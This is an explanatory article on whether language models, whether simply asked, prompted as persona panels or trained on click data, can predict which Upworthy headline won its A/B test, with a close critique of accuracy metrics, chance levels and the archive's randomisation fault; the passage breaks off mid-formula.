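# Language models as simulated audiences for predicting which headline wins an A/B test

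## What is a simulated audience, and which real headline tests is it checked against?

Upworthy, an American media website that started in 2012, used to try out several headlines on its readers before it settled on one. For an article about New York's water supply and fracking (the extraction of gas by fracturing rock), it tried three. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, print the counts:

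| Headline | Clicks | Impressions | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply | 15 | 2,675 | 0.56% |
| How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes | 19 | 2,639 | 0.72% |
| Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking | 34 | 2,734 | 1.24% |

The last column is clicks divided by the number of times readers were shown the headline. The Yoko Ono headline drew clicks at more than twice the rate of the plainest one, and Upworthy had to show readers the three headlines about 8,000 times to find that out. Could a language model have predicted the winner from the headlines alone?

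A simulated audience is a language model used to predict how readers would respond to a text. Researchers can check its predictions against Upworthy's surviving records by comparing the headline the model picks with the one readers clicked most.

### How a headline test works, and what it costs

An A/B test shows two or more versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares how the groups respond. Random assignment spreads evening readers, opponents of fracking and Beatles fans about evenly across the groups, so that only the headline differs systematically between them. If Upworthy had instead shown the Yoko Ono headline in the evening and the plain one in the morning, the difference in clicks might have come from the time of day rather than the wording. Each showing of a headline to a reader is an impression, and the click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions.

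In an interview study of US newsrooms, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) report that a digital newsroom might test as many as a dozen headlines on a single article. The New York Times, quoted in the blog post *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021), says it shows one headline to half of its homepage readers and another to the rest for about half an hour.

While a test runs, though, the publisher keeps showing some readers headlines that will lose. The three fracking headlines drew 68 clicks between them. If all 8,048 impressions had gone to the Yoko Ono headline, and readers had kept clicking at the same rate, Upworthy would have had about 100. Ye and colleagues point out that this loss matters more in news than elsewhere, because articles typically go stale within a day or two. By the time a publisher has tested for long enough to be sure of the best headline, readers may have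 lost interest in the story.

A model's prediction requires no readers. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify write that organisations have become interested in replacing human participants with language models because doing so is faster and cheaper.

### The Upworthy Research Archive

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) report that Upworthy had 80 million unique viewers in November 2013, and they credit it and its contemporaries with finding the style now called clickbait. In one early success, the founders took a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". It attracted 17 million views, according to Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) in *When curiosity gaps backfire*.

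In 2017 Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide, which shared the test records with academics. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) documented and published them in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The archive covers all 32,487 A/B tests that Upworthy ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 versions, which received about 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. The average CTR across the archive is 1.52%, so the fracking article had a below-average CTR even with its best headline.

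Each row describes one "package", Upworthy's word for a headline together with the image and short excerpt that could go with it. The row gives the headline text, an ID number for the image, the time the package was created, the impressions and the clicks. Packages from the same test share a test number, so a researcher can regroup the three fracking headlines. Some columns are easy to misread. The "significance" column holds the output of a formula that compared a package with earlier packages on the same pages. Upworthy's engineers kept changing the formula, and it did not measure statistical significance. The "winner" column marks the package that the editors chose to publish, which was not always the best performer. Prediction studies therefore treat the package with the highest observed CTR as the winner.

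Upworthy showed these packages on its own pages as previews of other articles, sometimes at the very bottom. The site ran only one test at a time. It counted an impression whenever it assigned a package to a browser session, even if the reader never scrolled far enough to see it. This lowers every CTR in the archive, but it should affect all the versions within a test about equally, so they can still be compared. Editors watched the counts come in and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough, which adds statistical noise to the results.

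The image files are missing. A model that reads only headlines cannot tell when a package won because of its picture, so researchers narrow the data. Ye and colleagues filter out the image tests and keep 17,681 tests with 77,245 headlines. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compare headlines only where the image and the lead paragraph were the same.

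The archive also contains nothing about individual readers, such as their age or politics, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to simulate them. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that they believed the audience changed considerably from test to test. If a story about a celebrity spread widely one day, that celebrity's fans would make up most of the people in whatever test was running, and they might be gone the next day. The staff had no figures to confirm this, but if they were right, a simulated audience has to represent a changing group of readers whose make-up nobody recorded.

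The only surviving record of reading time is a daily average for the whole site, so we can't tell whether someone who clicked on a headline read the article or felt cheated after one sentence.

Matias and colleagues randomly divided the tests into an exploratory set of 4,873, a confirmatory set of 22,743 and a hold-out set of 4,871, each balanced across weeks. They split the data because a researcher who tries enough hypotheses on this many tests will find some that fit by chance. Under the process described on the Upworthy Research Archive's website, researchers explore the exploratory set, submit an analysis plan to a journal's reviewers, and only then run the plan on the confirmatory set. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) followed this approach in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They used the exploratory tests to settle their hypotheses, then checked them on the 22,743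 confirmatory tests.

Anyone has been able to download the full archive since August 2021, and people who train models on it tend to choose their own ways of splitting the data. Ye and colleagues use 70% of their headline tests for training and 20% for the final evaluation. Jung and An pool the exploratory and confirmatory sets and split them by date, training on tests from before October 2014 and evaluating only on later ones. Because the archive is public, its results may be in a language model's training text, and the model could then reproduce a result instead of predicting it. Persson and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model they used, and found none.

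### The fault in the randomisation

In 2023 a scholar told the archive's team that the versions in some tests had received suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions, according to an account on the archive's website (Matias, 2024). This should rarely happen if a website assigns readers at random and in equal shares. The team plotted the worst cases and found that the imbalance started in June 2013 and stopped in January 2014. Upworthy's former engineers could not remember a code change that would explain it, but they had a theory about the cause.

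The theory concerns the cache, an outside service that stored copies of Upworthy's pages and served them during bursts of traffic. Upworthy's own software still chose a version at random each time it received a request for a page. But the cache seems to have requested a page once and served that copy to everybody until it expired, then requested the page again and perhaps received a different version. The headline that readers saw in those months would therefore have depended on when they arrived. The size of the imbalances varies with the hour of the day at which the test went up, which fits this theory. No configuration records from the cache survive to confirm it.

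If the theory is right, these tests have the flaw that random assignment is meant to prevent. For example, if evening visitors click more than morning visitors whatever the headline, the version that happened to be cached during the evening will look better than it is.

In the formal notice, *Author Correction* (2024), Matias, Munger and colleagues date the problem from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. It may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. They advise researchers to leave all these tests out of any causal analysis and have added a column that marks them.

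Seven teams had by then published causal research based on the archive. They repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and Matias reports that no finding changed materially. That is less reassuring for research on simulated audiences than for those findings. Several of the teams were estimating averages over many thousands of tests, which a faulty minority affects little. Someone who scores a predictor treats the recorded winner of each test as the right answer. If a fifth of those winners are doubtful, a good predictor can look worse than it is, and a model trained on the same records also learns from the errors.

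Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Jung and An drop every test from the period, and Persson and colleagues drop the tests marked in the archive. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, includes tests from the period in the main analysis (42 of the 190 selected) and then repeats the analysis without them. Ye and colleagues explain how they filtered out image tests but do not mention the fault in their account of the data, so their figures probably include some suspect tests.

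They also give no date for the fracking test, so it is unclear whether it ran during the bad months. Its three headlines' impression counts were within 4% of one another, as they should be under proper randomisation, but a cache that happened to alternate evenly could have produced the same counts.

### Asking a model, asking a panel, training on clicks

Persson and colleagues describe the basic way to run an A/B test on a language model. The experimenter tells the model what kind of person to be, shows it one version, records the response, and repeats this as many times as needed. For headlines, researchers have asked a model directly, used a panel of simulated personas, or used a model trained on click data.

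An asked model gets only a prompt and has not been trained on click records. Ye and colleagues show OpenAI's GPT models all the headlines from a test, labeled with letters, and ask which is the catchiest. Persson and colleagues present one headline at a time and ask for its CTR in hundredths of a percent, so an answer of 80 means 0.80%. They ask ten times and average the answers, because the model's answer varies. Ye and colleagues also try prompts that include a few past tests with their winners. A model given such a prompt still counts as asked, because the examples don't change its internal settings.

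In a persona panel, the researcher prompts a language model to answer as several described readers, then combines the answers. The panel in Maiorano's study has ten members. One is a 38-year-old working mother who checks Facebook in the evening and is drawn to headlines about family and health. Another is a 60-year-old man who clicks on political and economic stories and distrusts hype. Each persona rates how likely it is to click on a headline three times, from 0 to 1, and the headline's score is the average of the thirty ratings. The fracking test would take 90 ratings. For comparison, the same model also gives thirty ratings per headline as a typical American reader of news on social media in 2014, with no further description.

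A varied panel is meant to resemble a real audience better than one generic reader does. But the ten descriptions are inspired by survey figures on Americans who use social media, and nobody can match them to Upworthy's readers because the archive does not describe those readers. The real tests also ran on Upworthy's website, whereas Maiorano acknowledges that the prompt describes somebody on social media and leaves out the image. The prompt that Persson and colleagues use also has the wrong setting, since it describes a Facebook user who sees the headline in the news feed. Many of Upworthy's readers did come from social media, but they had already followed a link to the site before they entered a test.

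A click-trained model has learned from recorded clicks. One way to build one is fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on new examples and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Ye and colleagues fine-tune a version of Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, and Jung and An fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. Both use LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights instead of changing the original ones. The other way keeps the language model unchanged and uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Ye and colleagues turn each headline into a list of 256 numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the headline's CTR from that list.

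Jung and An, who call their click-trained models "grounded", give an example in which a model's prediction changed after it was trained on clicks. Two headlines introduced the same article about Batman. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a CTR of 1.20%, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. When asked without click training, Qwen3-8B picked the second headline, and so did Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5.5. After training on clicks, Qwen3-8B picked the first. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because Jung and An selected it by a rule that required both asked models to be wrong and the click-trained one to be right.

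All of these predictors score headlines or choose between them before any reader has seen them. Developers could therefore use any of them as a reward model, meaning a model that scores outputs, to train a headline-writing model to score higher.

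## What do the accuracy figures measure?

Published figures for how often a model picks Upworthy's winning headline differ widely. Jung and An report 87.4% for their main model and cite a study by Sirsat and colleagues in which a small model trained on clicks scored 35.70%. But Jung and An's model scores only 47.0% when they measure accuracy another way, so much of the gap comes from what researchers count as a correct prediction.

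### Pairs and whole tests

Pair accuracy is the share of headline pairs in which the model picks the one with the higher observed CTR. Random guessing gives 50%. Top-1 accuracy is the share of tests in which the model's first choice has the highest observed CTR. Random guessing is right half the time in a test of two headlines and a quarter of the time in a test of four, so the chance level for a set of tests is the average of one divided by the number of headlines in each test. The chance level for Jung and An's evaluation tests is 25.1%.

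Suppose a model ranks the three fracking headlines with "Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" first, the Yoko Ono headline second and the water supply headline last. Readers clicked most on the Yoko Ono headline, so the model is right if a researcher scores only whether it ranked that headline above the water supply one, but wrong if the researcher scores its first choice.

| Study and model | What the researchers counted | Chance | Score |
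|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, July 2024, fine-tuned Llama-3 | Pairs with a significant difference | 50% | 83.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, November 2024, fine-tuned Llama-3 | First choice in whole tests | 33.0% (as stated) | 46.9% |
| Jung and An, click-trained Qwen3-8B | The clearest pair in each test | 50% | 87.4% |
| Jung and An, the same model | First choice in whole tests | 25.1% | 47.0% |

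Top-1 accuracy is lower than the pair score partly because the model has to rank the winner above every rival at once. If it had an 87.4% chance of ranking the winner above each of three rivals, and these chances were independent, it would rank the winner first 67% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a model that rates the winner highly will tend to put it above all three, so the figure should be even higher. But Jung and An's model ranks the winner first only 47.0% of the time. The rest of the drop comes from headlines that the pair score leaves out.

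### Which pairs count

For each test, Jung and An pick the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in CTR and use it only if that difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Two equally good headlines would pass this check by luck about one time in twenty. They found such a pair in 2,892 of their 4,305 evaluation tests (67%). The 87.4% figure excludes the remaining third of the tests, all of which are included in the 47.0% figure.

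Even within this selection, the winner is easier to predict when the gap in CTR is wider. Jung and An divided the pairs into three equal groups by the size of this gap. One of their smaller models trained on clicks was right on 79.8% of the pairs with the narrowest gaps and 87.1% of those with the widest. Opus 5.5, which they prompted without training it on clicks, was right on 67.3% and 77.5%.

Ye and colleagues changed their accuracy measure between two versions of the *LOLA* paper. In the July 2024 draft, they scored models only on headline pairs with a significant difference, and reported 82.5% for a predictor built on embeddings and 83.4% for fine-tuned Llama-3. In the November 2024 version, they scored whole tests instead, and the figures became 46.3% and 46.9%. The predictors also differ slightly, because they trained the July ones to choose between two headlines and the November ones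 to predict the click-through rate of a single headline. But both versions used the same archive and fine-tuned the same base model. The July abstract gives an accuracy of "around 82-84%", while the November one describes "marginally higher accuracy than random predictions".

There are 39,158 July pairs, 28% of the 140,655 pairs in the headline tests. Ye and colleagues argue that the other 72% matter little to a publisher, because choosing between two headlines that don't differ significantly has no substantial effect on clicks. But Upworthy showed each headline to so few readers that headlines without a significant difference often aren't equally good.

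### How much of a win is luck?

The median headline package in the archive received 3,117 impressions, and the average CTR in the headline tests was 1.35%, so a typical headline drew about 42 clicks. If Upworthy had shown the same headline to another 3,100 readers, the number of clicks would have been somewhat different, usually within six or seven of 42.

The difference between two headlines' CTRs is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. When both headlines have a CTR near p and n impressions each, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For a CTR of 1.35% and 3,100 impressions, this is 0.29 percentage points, so the two CTRs must differ by about 0.57 percentage points, or roughly 42% of the average CTR. For example, 51 clicks against 33 would just be significant, but 50 against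 33 would not.

Most publishers would welcome a headline that drew 20% more clicks, but a difference that large would be statistically significant in only about 15% of comparisons of this size.

In the fracking test, the Yoko Ono headline beat the water supply headline by 34 clicks to 15 (z of about 2.65). It beat the runner-up by 34 to 19 (z of about 1.94), just short of significance. We can therefore be fairly confident that it was better than the water supply headline, but less confident that it was the best of the three. A researcher who selects significant pairs would keep only the first comparison, while one who calculates top-1 accuracy would still treat the Yoko Ono headline as the right answer.

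Few tests have a clear winner. Among 1,695 tests with at least 3,000 impressions per headline, Maiorano found only 190 (11%) in which the winner beat every rival by a statistically significant margin after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Under a looser check, which compared the winner only with the runner-up and made no such adjustment, 399 qualified.

Maiorano warns that even these checks may overstate the evidence for the winners. The formulas assume a test length fixed in advance, but Upworthy's editors decided when to stop as the results came in. An editor who stops as soon as one headline pulls ahead will sometimes stop when its lead is due to chance.

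Scoring a model only on tests with a clear winner can change its top-1 accuracy as much as switching to a different model. Maiorano prompted GPT-4.1 without training it on click data, and it reached 61.7% top-1 accuracy on such tests. Jung and An's model, which was trained on click data, reached 47.0%, but they scored it on close contests too, so we can't conclude that GPT-4.1 is the better predictor.

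### The highest score a predictor could reach

A predictor that knew every headline's true CTR, the rate it would settle at with unlimited impressions, would always choose the best headline. Its choice would still count as wrong under the top-1 measure whenever another headline came out ahead by chance in Upworthy's records.

How often the best headline wins its test depends on how close the headlines are. In a test of four headlines with 3,100 impressions each, a headline that is truly 20% better than three equal rivals will finish first about 65% of the time, so no predictor could expect to score higher than that on tests like this. If the best headline is only 10% better, the limit is about 44%.

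A live test has the same problem, though the published scores hide it. Ye and colleagues conclude that language models cannot match the accuracy of experiments. But when they calculate top-1 accuracy, the experiment supplies the right answers, so it would score 100% by definition. Suppose Upworthy had run the test above twice, with a best headline 20% better than the other three. The two runs would have agreed on the winner only about 46% of the time. (The resemblance to the published scores is a coincidence, since the 20% is made up.)

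Ye and colleagues, Jung and An, and Maiorano do not estimate the accuracy ceiling for the real archive, which would require knowing how widely the true CTRs differ within tests. Some of the differences must be real, because if all headlines were equally good, only about one in five tests of four headlines would contain a significant pair, and Jung and An found one in 67% of their tests. Still, the ceiling is below 100%, perhaps far below, so a top-1 accuracy of 47% does not mean that the model misjudged the headlines in the other 53% of tests.

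Luck still affects the selected pairs, but less. Among 140,655 pairs of equally good headlines, about 7,000 would show a significant difference by chance. The 39,158 pairs in the July draft therefore probably include some whose recorded winner was no better than the loser.

### What would guessing score?

Interpreting a top-1 score requires knowing how accurate random guessing would be, which is unclear in the *LOLA* paper. Ye and colleagues put it at 33.02%, but their table of test sizes implies about 25%, because half the tests had four headlines, more than a third had five or more, and only 14% had two or three.

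That table covers all 17,681 headline tests, but the authors evaluated their models on 3,263 of them. Upworthy sometimes tested a headline again in a new experiment, so the authors removed duplicates to avoid evaluating the models on headlines from their training data. The evaluation tests contain 12,039 headlines, or 3.7 per test, compared with 4.37 in the full set. Guessing is more accurate when a test has fewer headlines. With an average of 3.7, the chance level must be at least 27%, and it could be 33% if many tests were reduced to two headlines. But the paper doesn't specify the sizes of the evaluation tests or which tests the 33.02% refers to.

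Smaller tests might also explain why the embedding predictor scored 46.3% on Ye and colleagues' main division of the data but only 40% to 41% on five other random divisions. They suggest that the main division happened to put easy tests in the evaluation set, but with more than 3,000 tests, chance should change the score by only a point or two. They don't report whether they removed duplicates only in the main division, but doing so would have made the tests in its evaluation set smaller and raised the score without improving the predictions.

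The chance level matters for comparing the two studies. Fine-tuned Llama-3 and Jung and An's model have almost the same top-1 accuracy, but if both stated chance levels are right, Llama-3 beat guessing by 14 percentage points and Jung and An's model by 22.

### Predicting later tests from earlier ones

For their main results, Ye and colleagues split the tests at random into training and evaluation sets. Their models could therefore learn from tests that ran after the ones they were predicting, which a publisher could not do. If readers' tastes were changing, this would inflate the scores.

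Splitting the tests by date rather than at random seems to have made little difference. When Ye and colleagues trained the embedding predictor on the earliest tests and evaluated it on the latest, its top-1 accuracy was 46.25%, against 46.28% with the random split. In the July draft, they report pair accuracies of 81.5% and 82.5% for the same comparison.

Jung and An, who divide their data by date throughout, also tried a longer gap between training and test data. They trained a simple classifier on pairs from before 25 June 2013 and tested it on pairs from 2015. Facebook had changed its news feed in August 2014, between the two periods, to show less clickbait. The classifier's accuracy was 3.3 points lower than when it had all the training data. But most of this loss may have come from having fewer examples, because training on an equally small sample of recent pairs lowered accuracy by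 1.9 points. How researchers divide the data by time therefore explains very little of the difference between 35% and 87%, at least within the 27 months that the archive covers.

### Had the models already seen the results?

A language model may have been trained on Upworthy's site as well as the public archive. The site published only the winning headlines, so a model trained on it could score well partly by recognising them. Three teams checked for signs of memorisation.

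Persson and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the first four words of 300 Upworthy headlines and asked it to complete them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its words and the real ones averaged 0.093, and no completion scored above 0.5. They cite earlier research that found scores of 0.1 to 0.3 for text that a model had not memorised.

Jung and An took 600 headlines, one winner and one loser from each of 300 tests, and gave Qwen3-8B the first half of each headline. It completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no more often than losers.

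Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI's embeddings for traces of the archive's numbers. For pairs of headlines with clearly different impression counts, they checked whether a predictor could identify from the embeddings which headline had been shown more often. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing. In the July draft, they add that a model would have learned little about winners from the archive, because the archive lists only impressions and clicks. This argument is weaker than the embedding test because the archive also has a "winner" column.

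These results make it unlikely that the models were reproducing the archive from memory, but a model can be influenced by text it cannot reproduce. Its training data might have included an Upworthy story under its winning headline, which could lead the model to treat that wording as slightly more natural than the versions that lost. The data might also have included research on which kinds of headline did well at Upworthy. Asking a model to complete headlines from their opening words would not detect either influence.

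Jung and An did not run these checks on the Claude models they asked to predict winners, and they did not test whether Qwen3-8B remembered click counts. They acknowledge that fine-tuning could draw on memories that a completion test misses, which would raise the scores of click-trained models. Any memory of the winners could only have helped the Claude models, so it cannot explain why they scored lower than the click-trained models.

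## How often does a model pick the winner when it is simply asked?

People find it hard to tell which of two Upworthy headlines won. Ye and colleagues showed undergraduates at a large public university 20 pairs each and asked which headline in each pair they found more attractive. On pairs with a statistically significant difference in click-through rate, the 202 students in a first survey picked the winner 45.2% of the time and the 339 in a second survey picked it 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Students who read the news every day did no better than the rest.

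The paper reports that neither score differs significantly from 50%. This is hard to accept for the first survey, because 45.2% would be three standard errors below 50% even if only 1,000 of its 3,809 answers had counted. The first survey also let students answer that both headlines seemed equally good. Ye and colleagues say they excluded those answers, but if some were counted as wrong, they would have pulled the score below 50%. The second survey did not offer that option, and its students scored barely above 50%.

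The students said which headline they liked, not which one they thought Upworthy's readers had clicked, and most of them would have been children when the tests ran. People trying to predict the clicks might do better. Professional editors might do better still, but neither survey tested them. Ye and colleagues note only that Upworthy's editors wrote these headlines and still needed an experiment to find the best one.

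The closest evidence on professionals comes from tests of web pages. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports on work at Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of such tests. Fifteen experts judged which version of a page had won. Dooskin measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The experts' kappa was 0.53 with one another but about 0 with the real results, so their shared idea of a good page did not predict what customers did.

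Dooskin also cites a contest in which more than 200 professionals predicted the results of eight page tests for prize money and got 2.3 right on average. Dooskin calls this no better than chance, which implies each question had about three possible answers.

### What the models scored

In 2024, language models that were simply asked to pick the winning headline did little better than the students. Ye and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT models to act as experts in digital media. Models sometimes favour the first option or a particular label, so the researchers shuffled the headlines and also tried labelling them with numbers and symbols instead of letters. Some prompts included two or five past tests, and in some of those the researchers deliberately marked the wrong headline as the winner.

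| Top-1 accuracy | No examples | Two examples | Two, wrong winners | Five examples | Five, wrong winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |

The paper puts chance accuracy at 33.0%, which may be too high. GPT-3.5 was close to that figure with every prompt, and GPT-4 was five to seven percentage points above it. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4.

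Correct examples did not help significantly more than wrong ones, so GPT-4 was learning little or nothing from them about what Upworthy's readers liked, although the examples may have made the task clearer. Every prompt used the same few examples, so a model choosing between headlines about fracking might have seen winning headlines on unrelated subjects.

The 2026 models do better. Jung and An asked Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to choose between two headlines. They measured pair accuracy on the clearest pair in each test, so their figures can't be compared directly with the top-1 scores above.

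| Model and prompt | Pairs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, "which headline would you click on?" | 2,892 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, which headline got the higher CTR | 2,892 | 57.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 600 | 60.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2,892 | 62.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with ten similar solved pairs | 2,892 | 71.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 2,892 | 72.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 600 | 70.2% |
| Opus 5.5, high reasoning, majority of five votes | 600 | 73.7% |

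The Qwen3-8B in the table is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. That does not explain its low score, because a compressed copy of the instruction-following version scored 56.5% on the CTR question. Opus 5.5 scored far higher than both, but its prompt named Upworthy and the years of the tests, so some of its answers could come from memory. Jung and An did not try a prompt without those details. They also tested no OpenAI or Google models, so their table does not show how well the best models from other companies would do.

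Headlines may be easier for a model to judge than web pages. Jung and An's pair accuracy of 72.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 if either answer is equally likely to be right. Dooskin showed screenshots from 330 page tests to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and obtained a kappa of 0.14, or 0.11 on the tests with a significant result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, did no better. But Jung and An selected clear pairs, which made their task easier.

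### More reasoning, more votes and better examples

For most of their runs, Jung and An sent Opus 5.5 ten pairs at a time and told it to answer without explanation. On a subset of 600 pairs, they had it reason at length before answering and took the majority of five votes on each pair, with the headlines in a random order each time. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.7%. A gain of 3.5 points on 600 pairs could be partly luck, and because the reasoning and the voting changed together, it is unclear which helped.

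Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from a panel of Gemini judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Getting the same answer from a second run also doesn't show that the answer is right. In one check, the panel's unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run in all 31 tests the two runs had in common, but they were slightly worse than chance at predicting which page had won.

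Examples helped Sonnet 5.5 more than they had helped GPT-4. For each pair of headlines, Jung and An looked up the ten most similar pairs among 4,928 past ones and put them in the prompt with their winners. They compared pairs by the difference between the two headlines' embeddings, so the lookup could match how the headlines differed as well as their subject. For the fracking test, it might have found other pairs in which only one headline mentions a celebrity. The closest example had an average cosine similarity of only 0.33, where 1 means that the two differences point the same way.

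Sonnet's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.2% with examples, but the true gain may be smaller. In another run without examples, Jung and An asked Sonnet about 2,292 of the same headline pairs, once in each order, and its average accuracy was 68.0%. Compared with that result, the examples added about three points. Jung and An also didn't try ten random examples or ten with the wrong winners, so we can't tell whether Sonnet learned about readers from the examples or only understood the task better.

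### How much the answer depends on the asking

Jung and An asked three models which headline got the higher CTR and, separately, which headline they would click on as readers. All three picked the winner less often when answering as readers. Sonnet 5.5 fell from 68.0% to 65.5%, the instruction-following Qwen3-8B from 56.5% to 51.8%, and Haiku 5.5 from 61.4% to 51.1%, which is close to guessing. The students in the survey also answered as readers, so part of their poor score may come from the question. Jung and An surveyed no people, and nobody has put both questions to the same group of human readers.

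A model's pick often depends on the order of the headlines. When Jung and An swapped the two headlines and repeated the CTR question, Sonnet changed its pick in 28% of pairs, Haiku in about a third and Qwen3-8B in almost half. If a pair counts as correct only when the model picks the winner in both orders, Sonnet's accuracy drops to 54.0%. When Sonnet picked the same headline both times, it was right 75.0% of the time. Asking in both orders takes one extra question per pair and lets a publisher discard the picks that depend on order and put more trust in the rest.

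The software used to reach a model can change its score. Jung and An gave Haiku 5.5 the same 600 pairs through two programs. It scored 60.3% through an API, which passes the prompt to the model directly, and 53.2% through the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code puts its own long instructions before the user's prompt and does not let the user control how randomly the model picks its words.

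Missing answers explain part of this gap. Haiku left 50 pairs unanswered through the command line and five through the API, and the scoring rule counts these as errors. If a missing answer instead counts as a vote for the second headline, the gap shrinks from 7.2 points to 4.3, and its confidence interval just reaches zero. But when Jung and An sent Sonnet questions about short videos and news articles by both routes, its accuracy was similar, yet it gave the same answer only 64% to 79% of the time.

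These differences are as large as many of those between models. A score for "Haiku 5.5" or "Sonnet 5.5" is a score for that model with a particular question, order and access route, so a publisher who changes any of these would need to measure again.

### Ten personas against one generic reader

Asking for a reader's choice lowered accuracy, but describing the different kinds of reader in a real audience might help. Maiorano tested this by comparing the ten-member persona panel with the generic reader, using thirty ratings per headline for each. Matching the number of ratings matters because an average of thirty is less noisy than a single rating, with or without personas.

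Maiorano ran the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 on the 190 tests that had a clear winner. Each model gave complete ratings for 188 of them.

| Model | Measure | Persona panel | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Top-1 accuracy | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top-1 accuracy | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Captured lift | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | Captured lift | 0.47 | 0.65 |

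Captured lift places the chosen headline's CTR on a scale from 0 (the worst in the test) to 1 (the best). In the fracking test, choosing "Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" would score only 0.23, because its CTR was much closer to the water supply headline's (the worst) than to the Yoko Ono headline's (the best).

The panel did worse on both measures with both models. Its top-1 accuracy was 15.7 points lower with Gemini (95% interval 7.1 to 24.0) and 19.7 points lower with GPT-4.1 (10.6 to 28.7). It was not clearly worse at finding the least-clicked headline.

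Gemini's generic reader may be better than its score suggests. It gave every headline the same average rating in 51 of the 188 tests, and Maiorano scores such ties at the rate of a random guess. If a guess is right about 30% of the time, the generic reader picked the winner in roughly 64% of the other tests. The panel of ten different readers rated all the headlines equally in only three tests, but most of the finer distinctions it made had little to do with clicks.

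The faulty randomisation does not explain the result. When Maiorano removed the tests from the affected months, the generic reader still led by 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1, but Gemini's advantage in ranking all the headlines of a test became uncertain.

The method of combining ratings does not seem to explain the panel's lower accuracy either. In an earlier, looser comparison on 399 Upworthy tests, Maiorano tried the median, an average without the extreme ratings, and several voting schemes. The panel's top-1 accuracy stayed between 34% and 39%, compared with 49% for the generic reader and 30% for guessing. The generic reader also did better on about 1,860 tests from the archive's confirmatory set, where Gemini's panel ordered about 54% of headline pairs correctly and its generic reader about 70%, excluding ties.

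Maiorano did not test why describing readers made predictions worse, but suggests that the generic reader may draw on general knowledge of headlines, which role-play could disturb. Another possible reason is that five of the ten personas dislike hype, tricks or familiar viral formats. One "avoids headlines that feel like tricks", and another is "fatigued by repetitive viral formats". Many people would say this about themselves, but Upworthy grew by writing such headlines, and its readers clicked on them. A panel that follows the descriptions would therefore mark down some of the winners. Removing those phrases and running the panel again would test this explanation.

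The result was reversed on Reddit, a forum where users vote on posts. Maiorano grouped posts that shared the same image under different titles and asked which title earned the largest share of upvotes. The panel chose the best title in 40.3% of about 600 groups, and the generic reader in 30.2%. This is weaker evidence than the Upworthy comparison. Nobody assigned the titles at random, so a post may have done well because of when it appeared, and Maiorano does not report how the 600 groups were chosen from a larger number. The analysis also settled ties by taking the first title in the list, so if the generic reader tied as often as it did on Upworthy, list order decided many of its choices. Neither the panel nor the generic reader did better than chance at ranking all the titles in a group.

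The main result covers one panel, one prompt and two inexpensive models, on tests that Maiorano selected by their outcomes, so it does not show that personas always hurt accuracy. Maiorano also has a commercial interest in tools that simulate readers. Because this panel did not beat the generic reader, a publisher should check that a panel does so before paying for it.

### Personas taken from data

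The tastes of Maiorano's personas were invented rather than drawn from records of behaviour. Researchers have also built personas from what people did.

Jung and An used Upworthy's own clicks. They sorted past headline pairs into eight clusters by their wording and had Sonnet 5.5 describe the kind of reader whose clicks would produce the winners in each cluster. Sonnet then judged new pairs as each of the eight readers, with eight solved pairs from that reader's cluster in the prompt. Jung and An did not count the eight answers equally. The weight of persona *k* on a headline pair *x* is proportional to

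exp(φₖ + τ · cos(e(x), μₖ)),

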